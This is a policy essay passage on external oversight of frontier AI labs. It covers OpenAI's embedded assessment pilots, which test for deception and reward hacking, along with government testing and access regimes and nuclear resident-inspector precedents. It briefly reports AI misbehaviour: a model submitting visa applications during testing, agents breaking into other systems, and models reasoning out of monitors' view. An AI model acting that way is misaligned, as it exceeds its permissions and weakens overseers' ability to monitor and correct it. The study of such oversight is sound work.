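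METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. The assessment is limited to that run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitors, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes OpenAI's descriptions at length.

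Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). Its staff will see a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, along with their raw written reasoning and many transcripts from earlier tests.

Goodfire examines what happens inside a model as it works. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it plans to publish some. *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may well make models safer, but Goodfire does not have much of a separate reporting line, because its findings go mainly to the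 people whose work it examines.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the conditions of the six-week pilot. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions.

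Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can halt a release. If that doesn't resolve a dispute, Transluce can take its concerns to the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. If everyone honours the agreement, the directors will therefore see any embarrassing passage that a manager could keep from the public.

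OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. Charnock and colleagues list cooling-off periods as a safeguard for trade secrets, because an assessor who has learned a lab's methods might take them to a competitor. The cooling-off period would also have to cover jobs at the assessed lab to guard against assessors writing lenient reports in the hope of being hired there.

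The rules about conversations are particularly restrictive. Apollo's assessors may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people. That helps assessors who know whom to ask for, but not an engineer who wants to mention a problem quietly and has good reason to be afraid after the October dismissals.

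### Whether OpenAI can veto a finding

Under the November terms, Transluce has editorial control of its report. Apollo's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, says OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Both organisations may tell readers how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Some reports have called these terms a veto over findings, but OpenAI cannot veto the assessors' conclusions. The terms improve on the 2025 contracts, under which OpenAI could refuse permission for the whole text.

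OpenAI has much more power over the evidence. It can redact the facts behind a conclusion, so readers may have to take the conclusion on trust. The ban on redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable is also easy to get around. An unfavourable finding about a training run will nearly always come with confidential details, and a hostile manager can object to those details without mentioning the finding.

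The agreement forbids Transluce to publish any results, good or bad, about internal-only models, so "veto" is accurate for this kind of result. These are the models outsiders otherwise know least about. The directors will still see the results.

Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an approved engineer tells an assessor that a monitor was off for a weekend during training. If Apollo has access to the monitoring logs and they show the gap, it can report the gap, subject to redaction. If it cannot access the logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers that it sought an attestation, did not get one, and had to limit its conclusions, but it cannot tell them about the monitor.

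A respectable argument for the rule is that engineers misremember things, and a formal statement commits the company in a way that a casual remark does not. But the rule works well only if assessors have broad access. The less they can check independently, the more their report depends on what the company is willing to confirm.

### The terms against the published standards

Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published in September, argues that meaningful testing needs employee-equivalent access. Apollo had also said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It went ahead anyway, but it treats the right to publicly explain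 the limits of its work as an essential part of the deal.

The table compares the November terms with outside recommendations. Charnock and colleagues recommended the quarterly reports, the published response and the route to government. The recommendations in the other rows come from the AI Evaluator Forum.

| Recommendation | November terms |
|---|---|
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Selected models, records and staff |
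| Candid one-to-one talks with relevant staff | Apollo may talk to approved employees, and to others only after involving OpenAI |
| Several organisations, free to publicise disagreements | Four organisations, but on largely separate subjects |
| Redactions only for a few critical interests, with a time limit | Redaction of confidential information generally, and no published results on internal-only models for Transluce |
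| Prompt, unfiltered contact with the board | Transluce can reach the board committee after trying its contact at OpenAI, and sends it the unredacted findings |
| Protection from retaliation | Not among the terms Transluce lists |
| Detailed public reports at least every quarter | Two reports from Apollo and one from Transluce |
| A published response from the lab to each set of recommendations | Not among the terms Transluce lists |
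| Serious unresolved concerns can go to government | Transluce's procedure ends with the board committee |

The pilots come closest to meeting the standards on openness about their own terms. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the Forum's standard for describing them, so readers will see how much the assessors could not examine.

The pilots are weakest on what happens after a finding. Charnock and colleagues want assessors in place continuously, partly to test whether a lab's repairs work, and accept periodic visits only as a stopgap. They also want the lab to publish which recommendations it plans to adopt and then report on its progress. Without something like this, a lab can receive a critical report and change nothing in response.

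Transluce gains some independence by refusing payment, since OpenAI has no fee to withhold. But Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with broader access. The two sides have not settled the details, so OpenAI can still punish an unwelcome report by letting the talks fail.

### The dispute over starting small

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said that employees often tell outside researchers what the researchers are missing, and that access to Slack would let assessors follow what employees tell one another. Korbak called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

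OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The claim about standards is only partly true. The Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier, but they did not bind any lab.

The case for a modest start is stronger than that reply. Each extra assessor increases the risk to trade secrets and takes up more of engineers' time. The METR and Redwood investigation showed that a small team can quickly have more logs than it can read, so wider access would be of limited use until assessors have more people and better tools. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilots do not meet Altman's pledge, but he still welcomes them as valuable work that OpenAI undertook voluntarily with credible partners.

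These arguments justify short visits and small teams, but they do much less to justify a rule that assessors must bring in the company when an unapproved employee approaches them. The assessors have already passed OpenAI's screening and signed its confidentiality terms, which weakens any argument that the rule protects its secrets. The rule will be hard to explain as a feature of an early pilot if OpenAI keeps it in later, larger assessments.

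By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about whether Apollo was getting even the announced access. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company intended to give. Chen added that OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions during the talks. Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access on offer was not enough to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine.

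Chen and Meinke could both be right about the facts if OpenAI meant to begin with one part of one model and add more later. But Apollo has only four months, and any time it spends negotiating leaves less for the assessment. If the scope stays as Meinke describes it, Apollo could not settle even the first of its four claims, because finding no harmful incentives in one part of a model's training would not rule them out in the rest. Apollo would also be largely unable to settle the other three claims, about strong tests, internal use and detectability.

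The dispute is the first real test of what an outside assessor can do when a lab resists. Within weeks, Meinke could say publicly that the scope was too narrow without losing a job or visa over it. A tester bound by the 2025 terms would have risked breaking a contract by saying the same thing. But publicity alone did not produce more access, and the executives Meinke criticised still had to decide how much Apollo would see.

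### Anthropic and the other labs since September

METR, an outside evaluator, has since published a report that was uncomfortable for Anthropic. In early November, METR assessed how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its development of new models. NPR reports that the findings raised concern about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and that some people responded by calling for new regulation. Anthropic had an established relationship with METR, so the episode provides little evidence of how it would treat a critical report from a newcomer whose text it can refuse to approve.

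In September, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft spoke in favour of embedding outside evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum cites their statements alongside those of Amodei and Altman, but cites none from Meta. These statements fall far short of the terms that Transluce and Apollo have made public. OpenAI's pilots show how much can change between a chief executive's post and a signed agreement, so it would be unwise to count general support as access.

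Several companies made further commitments in the White House Accord of autumn 2026, and some law already requires outside checks. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. A hostile leader could not simply cancel such an audit. But the developer chooses and hires the auditor, and a yearly compliance check does not put anyone inside the lab when a training run goes wrong.

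## Government staff and their access to AI labs

There is no public record of any government stationing an official inside a frontier AI lab the way regulators station resident inspectors at nuclear plants. A secret arrangement is possible, because the American government will not reveal the contents of its framework for testing advanced models. In every publicly known arrangement, officials get access to models or documents. Outside the European Union, this access mostly depends on the lab's consent.

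### What governments can see, and by what right

The American body with the longest record of testing models is a small unit of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the centre has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It has dealt with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden years, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

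In June 2026 Trump created a second route with Executive Order 14409. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the order told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to design a framework that gives the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that the access comes with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. A clause in the order, quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, rules out using it to create a mandatory licence or permit.

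The White House said in August that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a lab is following the framework. The framework probably also misses the models that matter most for embedded oversight, because the thirty days are counted back from a release and a lab may never release a model it builds for its own use. Leicht points out that OpenAI revealed such a model, stronger than anything it sold, a week after launching GPT-6 Astra.

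In October the administration went a little further when its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and fix it at once. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt to exert more power over the developers. The instruction followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested. It still relies on the lab to notice the behaviour and disclose it.

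Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of a government ministry, also gets access to models by agreement and has no statutory power to demand it. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, and it still publishes its findings. In December 2026 it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

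Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, and it can compel them to give access. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026), it can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose large fines. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission request access to a model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. An expert with the source code could learn a great deal about a model, but Article 92 does not provide for anyone to stay in the company and watch the next one being trained.

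The Commission's authority over internal testing is also uncertain. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers the tests in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other systems. The argument may soon matter, because on 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

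| Body | What it can get | Legal footing | If the lab refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Models to test before release | Voluntary agreements | No penalty |
| NSA-led group | The most capable models, for up to 30 days before release | Voluntary framework under an executive order | No penalty |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models to test | Voluntary agreements | No penalty |
| European Commission | Information, and access to models and source code | The AI Act | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

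### CAISSI and the White House

Government testers also have superiors, who may have their own reasons to want unwelcome findings played down. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The account, which ABC News carried, relies on two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. CAISSI is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. Critics told the news agency they feared that politics would now shape CAISSI's decisions, and that findings might be altered or muted to suit the technology industry.

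An earlier report, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), described a more formal change. It relays an account in *The Information* that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months before. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House AI policymaking.

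When the Associated Press asked about CAISSI, the White House did not answer the specific questions. It replied that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his science advisers to report on AI risks, and would ensure continued American leadership in AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says the report is to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. None of this explains who decides what CAISSI's testers may conclude or publish.

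There is a decent case for the move. A centre close to the president could gain prominence and money, and a warning that reaches Kratsios directly is more likely to get a response than one that stays within the Commerce Department. CAISSI also had little standing to lose. When Trump signed the June order, the department had only a consultative role in designing the framework, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains, and some officials complained that the new group would repeat work CAISI was already doing.

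But the White House also promotes the industry, and it has made its own agreement with the labs. Suppose a CAISSI official inside a lab finds, a week before a launch the president has praised, that nobody is monitoring the model's agents. The lab's leaders could call the White House without restricting the official's access to the building, logs or interviews. If the official's superiors there wanted the launch to go ahead, they could keep the finding from going any further. The official would be independent of the lab but would still have no reliable way to get the finding to anyone who would act on it.

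An informal reporting line makes this harder to detect. A formal transfer produces an order that Congress can request, whereas a spoken request to keep an office informed may leave no record. Publication would be a partial check, because readers could compare the centre's findings with what officials did about them, but CAISI has stopped publishing its reports. Job security is also weak. The centre's director was out within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. No one has shown that the White House changed a finding or that its involvement caused the halt in publishing, but an outsider would have difficulty showing either while the reports are unpublished.

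### The White House Accord

The administration's two-page agreement with the labs dates from 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists those who signed it with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Later lists replace xAI with its owner, SpaceX.

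The accord calls for four layers of checks. First, each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release, and should make sure that the models do not break into other systems. Second, a separate internal team should verify that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive reports from the people running the controls, the internal team and the auditor, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

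If a company follows the accord, its internal checkers will be able to report to directors without depending on the chief executive's goodwill, which is a better reporting arrangement than most safety staff have had. But the accord's four layers do not specify who sets the checkers' pay or who may dismiss them, so a company could comply in full and leave both decisions to management. News of the dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang broke two days after Brockman signed. The accord sends the auditor's findings to the board and does not give any government official a place in the lab.

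The accord also carries no penalty for noncompliance. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex, which suggests little appetite for putting government inspectors in labs. Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

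The companies set deadlines at a meeting with the task force on 3 December. Stan lists them from the White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of the independent board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

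These deadlines make it easier to embarrass a company that does nothing, but they are much less useful against one that does the minimum. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, notes that the signatories have not fully defined the "key areas" the controls must monitor. A company could therefore hire an auditor in December to check controls that have no minimum standards until the end of January and whose scope is still partly undefined. A hostile lab would want to settle the auditor's contract then, while it can still define the job narrowly.

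### Officials or outside evaluators

Leicht would send outside evaluators into the labs instead of government officials. He thinks engineers would shut officials out, and that their presence would remind Americans of the Communist Party's committees in Chinese companies. He also thinks that giving the security agencies too large a role would concentrate power far from democratic control.

CAISSI's troubles support his point about the contest between agencies over AI policy. If an agency builds up a team of experts and then loses that contest, the experts lose their influence too, whereas outside evaluators can work for whichever office wins.

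Leicht proposes permanently placing a few evaluators in each lab. They would follow its internal messages, read logs and ask to interview executives. After an incident, a senior official would call the chief executive and ask the lab to let evaluators investigate. The evaluators could call their government contact but could not give orders. Leicht expects labs to comply without a law, since OpenAI and Anthropic would not want to endanger their share offerings by suing, and Meta and xAI would not want to fall out with the administration. He admits that this approach is "not precisely constitutional" and would prefer legislation, but doubts that Congress will act in time.

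Evaluators who get on well with a lab may go easy on it. Leicht argues that this danger is greater while labs can choose whether to admit evaluators, and that a government mandate would let evaluators be more adversarial. That seems right as far as contracts go. Transluce, for instance, needs OpenAI's agreement to return in 2027, but would not under a mandate. Friendships between evaluators and lab staff are harder to deal with. Leicht suggests rotating evaluators and using more organisations, but concedes that the government would still need some expertise of its own to supervise them, and calls this an open problem.

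His proposal also has a weakness on the government side. The evaluators' employer would be independent, but they would have a telephone line to the same White House that CAISSI's staff reportedly now answer to. If officials there chose to ignore a problem, the evaluators would have no authority to act on it. Officials could also send evaluators into a company they disliked to gain leverage over it. Leicht acknowledges that so much discretion will make people who distrust the administration uneasy, but he accepts this in exchange for some public control over the labs.

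Officials also know things that outside evaluators do not. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing that no private company can replicate. An evaluator without a security clearance may be unable to judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen would help an attacker. That is a good reason to have officials test models for such dangers, but they can do so without being permanently based in the lab. Leicht's evaluators are better placed to judge whether engineers ignore their own alarms, which requires someone on site.

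### Amodei's plan for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require frontier labs to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in development.

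A law would stop labs from simply refusing government staff access, which is their easiest defence. It could also set the terms that OpenAI and its assessors have been negotiating, such as which staff an evaluator may speak to without the company's involvement. Anthropic has insisted on approving newcomers' reports despite Amodei's September promise, which is a reason to put these terms in writing.

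David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), which means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. The suspicion is reasonable when a chief executive proposes the rules for his own market. Anthropic can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a small competitor can, so a law that applied to small developers could protect the leaders from competition. Much would depend on how large a lab had to be before the duties applied.

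The charge of regulatory capture is less convincing as an objection to embedded evaluators. Amodei's plan would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, and a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would be unlikely to seek that. Voluntary agreements do not prevent capture either. Under the accord, the six companies develop safety standards among themselves, and no regulator has to approve them. Capture would be a more serious danger if a law let each lab choose its evaluators, or let the labs jointly decide who qualified.

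Politics is the more immediate obstacle. Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse, with House Speaker Mike Johnson saying technology had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete. Even if the law passed, someone in government would have to read the evaluators' findings and decide, perhaps within days, whether a training run was dangerous enough to stop. CAISSI would be a natural candidate, but its budget is small and its acting director also runs its parent institute.

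## Resident inspectors at American nuclear sites

Two American agencies have based inspectors at nuclear sites for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects commercial power plants and can shut them down. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) oversees safety at the sites that make and maintain nuclear weapons, but can only advise. In 2018 the Department of Energy, which owns the weapons sites, restricted what the DNFSB's staff could see. The resulting dispute lasted almost four years and is unusually well documented because Congress had its auditors investigate.

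### The safety board and its powers

The secretary of energy both operates and regulates the nuclear weapons sites, so the Department of Energy largely checks itself. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 because of growing concern about how well the department protected workers and the public, according to Sosson's *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026). The president appoints the board's five members. At the time of *Nuclear Safety* (2020), a Government Accountability Office audit, the board oversaw more than 150 facilities at ten sites and had ten positions for resident inspectors, two at each of five sites. The inspectors watch daily operations and write weekly reports to the board, which employs them, so site managers don't control their findings or careers.

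Under its statute, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the safety board may subpoena witnesses and documents, and the secretary must supply any report the board requires. The board has no authority to stop work, and the statute expressly bars it from delaying construction of a new facility.

The safety board's main tool is the formal recommendation, which the energy secretary can reject, but usually only in public. The secretary must accept or reject each recommendation in writing. After a rejection, the board can reaffirm or revise the recommendation, and the secretary must then publish a final decision with reasons and send it to committees of Congress. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, the president decides instead.

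### What Order 140.1 restricted

From 2001, staff had to cooperate fully with the safety board under a departmental manual, the first version of which the department had developed with the board in 1996. On 14 May 2018, the department replaced the manual with Order 140.1, which it wrote without the board. GAO found that several of the order's provisions conflicted with the statute or with long-standing practice. The table compares those provisions with the law as Congress amended it in December 2019.

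| Subject | Order 140.1 | Statute since December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what access is necessary | The department, because the order left out the words "as the Board considers necessary" | The safety board |
| Drafts and internal deliberations | The department could withhold drafts and close the meetings that produced them | No exception for deliberations, but the safety board must keep protected material confidential |
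| Facilities | The order exempted those in the lower hazard categories | Access regardless of hazard category |
| Workers | "Public health and safety" covered only people beyond the site boundary | The safety board's mission includes employees and contractors |
| Personal records | The department could refuse if release would violate the Privacy Act | No separate exception |

The exemption for lower-hazard facilities covered those where an accident would have serious effects only nearby. A staff analysis by the DNFSB (2018) estimated that the order could limit oversight to 29% of the department's defence nuclear facilities. The safety board would have had no role at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store for radioactive waste in New Mexico.

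The order also disrupted conversations between the safety board's inspectors and the contractors, who run the weapons sites and employ most of the people there. Contractor representatives at Los Alamos, Savannah River and Pantex told GAO it was unclear whether their staff could talk to the inspectors without a government official present. OpenAI has written a comparable restriction into its terms for Apollo's assessors, but at the weapons sites, vague wording and poor training were enough to make people hesitate. In January 2020, some 20 months after the order took effect, one contractor's liaison with the safety board had only recently heard of it.

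### The department's reasons

The department argued that the manual had blurred the line between an outside adviser and the people responsible for running the sites. Some of its complaints were fair. Under the manual, the safety board could accept or reject the department's plans for carrying out recommendations, a power the statute does not give it. In April 2017 the directors of the national laboratories complained that the department had let the safety board become the de facto regulator of all its operations, including work unrelated to weapons. Staff had been trying to replace the manual since 2006. A presidential order on cutting regulation revived the effort in 2017, and the department's stated goals included lower costs and more efficient laboratories.

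These are good reasons to remind laboratories that advice is not binding and to stop them applying it to civilian work, but not to withhold information. An adviser who cannot give orders can only persuade, and needs information to do so. The department also had trouble explaining its new position on workers, because it had accepted at least seven recommendations on worker safety since 1990 without disputing the safety board's authority to make them.

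The drafting process suggests that the department did not want the safety board's opinion. The board formally asked for the draft in December 2017. Its chairman received a copy on 26 April 2018, 18 days before the order took effect, and sent back suggestions. The department adopted some of them but kept the limits on facilities and workers.

### Refusals at Pantex and delays elsewhere

The clearest refusal was at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. Groups of experts there study whether the safety measures for this work are adequate. They hear briefings, watch demonstrations and then deliberate over which problems belong in their report. The safety board's staff had observed these studies since the 1990s. In spring 2018 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, told the staff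 they could no longer attend the deliberations, and they attended none in 2019.

The NNSA said the experts needed to speak freely, and that its own senior leaders stayed away from the meetings for the same reason. It offered the safety board a briefing after each meeting. The safety board replied that it could not do independent analysis from other people's summaries.

The NNSA was partly right, because an engineer may hesitate to voice a half-formed doubt in front of an inspector. But if the group dismisses a doubt, the final report and the briefing may both omit it. An inspector in the room could judge whether the group had a good reason to dismiss it. A lab could use the NNSA's argument to keep assessors out of the meeting where it decides whether a model is safe to release.

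Elsewhere, the department supplied documents but often took longer. At Savannah River in South Carolina, the NNSA office required five senior managers to review every document before it went to the safety board's headquarters. The department's environmental office at the same site let contractors answer directly. Between January 2017 and July 2020, the environmental office received about 3,700 requests and the NNSA office about 550, yet the NNSA office's median response time rose more. At Los Alamos in New Mexico, the environmental office sent every document through a single approver, while the NNSA office let contractors reply directly.

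All four offices worked under the same order, so local leaders evidently had a lot of discretion over how much it obstructed inspectors. A hostile manager could therefore have slowed the inspectors down without refusing them anything.

The safety board was able to get individual documents by appealing to the managers' superiors. In January 2020 it wrote to the secretary about five overdue requests at Los Alamos, some dating from September, and soon received most of the information. A letter in May about ten requests at Savannah River had the same effect. Senior officials told GAO they had not known about the delays, although the safety board said it had raised them before. The department pointed out that it had provided more than 4,000 documents in the two years after the order. The cut-off was therefore partial, but the safety board had to ask a member of the cabinet for routine paperwork.

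### How the safety board regained access

The safety board held three public hearings on the order between August 2018 and February 2019. Acting chairman Hamilton (2018) wrote to the secretary, offering to help revise the order if the department suspended it. The secretary replied in December that the order did not hinder oversight, and left it in force.

Hamilton told a House committee in April 2019 that he saw little direct risk to the safety board's access, because the department's orders do not bind the board. But he worried that the board might have to rely on subpoenas, which would slow its work. Inspectors need information every day and cannot go to court for each document.

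Congress changed the statute on 20 December 2019, in the defence act for fiscal 2020. The secretary must now provide "prompt and unfettered access" instead of "ready access", and may refuse information only to a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need the information for their duties. If the secretary denies a written request, the safety board must receive written notice. The secretary and the board must also each report such denials to the congressional defence committees twice a year. Their first reports, in February 2020, both described the dispute over Pantex.

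The new law did not immediately open the meetings. In April 2020 an NNSA official turned a resident inspector away from another deliberation, citing Order 140.1, which the department had not yet replaced. The safety board protested to the secretary on 16 April. A week later the head of the NNSA agreed to admit the board's staff on a trial basis, only as observers, but reserved the right to exclude them if the chair of the expert group asked.

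In June 2020 the Department of Energy replaced its earlier order with *DOE O 140.1A, Interface with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. Congress had told the department to collaborate with the safety board, but the department drafted the revision alone and then asked for comments. The board agreed that the new text resolved its legal objections.

The two sides still disagreed about when the secretary could refuse information to someone who did not need it. The safety board thought the secretary could refuse only particular individuals, while some of the department's lawyers suggested a broader reading. GAO recommended a written agreement. Deputy energy secretary David Turk and safety board chair Joyce Connery signed one in February 2022, as Exchange Monitor's *Deal makes clear DOE to fully cooperate with DNFSB fact finding* reported.

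The Department of Energy and DNFSB's *Supplementary Agreement for Memorandum of Understanding* (2022) sets out how this should work in practice:

- Resident inspectors get the same access as site employees, including databases, electronic logs, meetings, and documents without a request form.
- Headquarters staff normally receive unclassified documents within 15 business days and classified ones within 20.
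- A reasonable number of the safety board's staff may observe the department's reviews, including the weapons safety studies, with the same access as members of the review team.
- Staff try to settle disputes at the site first, then take them to more senior officials, aiming to finish within 20 business days.

Either side can end the supplementary agreement with 90 days' notice, though the statute would remain.

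The safety board now has stronger formal access rights than it had before 2018, but its actual access had only partly recovered by the time of GAO's audit in 2020. Inspectors were back at Pantex on a trial basis, and some offices were still slow to provide documents. The 2022 terms address both problems, but they are promises, and sites could still apply them unevenly. The repair was also slow, since Pantex kept the safety board out of deliberations for almost two years, and an AI lab could train and release several generations of models in that time.

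### A safety board with one member

Since 2025 the safety board's vacancies have been a bigger problem than access. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) noted that the board had not had all five members since before the pandemic. The board needs three members for a quorum, and Connery's retirement in January 2025 left it with two. Acting chairman Thomas Summers finished his term on 18 October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). Lee's term runs until October 2027.

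The defence act that restored the inspectors' access also made these vacancies harder to avoid. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) reports that the act stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired. A president who wants a weaker safety board can therefore leave seats empty without dismissing anyone. Vacancies do not prove hostility, though. DNFSB's *Press Releases* show that the board also lost its quorum in October 2023, under a different president.

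The Spokesman-Review reported in October 2025 that the safety board would lose the power to issue formal recommendations by January 2026 unless it gained new members. Its press releases list no new member after Lee, so it probably entered 2026 without that power. Before leaving, Summers delegated some authority to senior officials, including the power to require reports from the department, according to Exchange Monitor. Shetty (2025) wrote in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that the agency was still working at limited capacity, including on a review of the plutonium facility at Los Alamos. Inspectors can still enter buildings and write reports, but without formal recommendations, the board can no longer make the secretary publicly accept or reject its advice.

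### The NRC's inspectors at commercial reactors

Under a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, a nuclear plant operator must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) resident inspectors immediate, unfettered access equivalent to that of regular plant employees, once they have identified themselves and met the security and radiation rules. The operator must also provide a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear them. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC normally rotates inspectors after no more than seven years at one site.

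These rights resemble those in the weapons sites' 2022 agreement, but they apply to a company that needs an NRC licence to operate. A resident inspector cannot close a plant, but the commission can order it to shut down and can suspend or revoke its licence. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. A company that obstructs an inspector therefore risks losing the plant's income, whereas the managers at Pantex risked a letter to the secretary and a report to Congress.

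### Davis-Besse

Even that combination of access and power failed at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, during a shutdown for refuelling and inspection, workers found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the reactor's high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started losing coolant.

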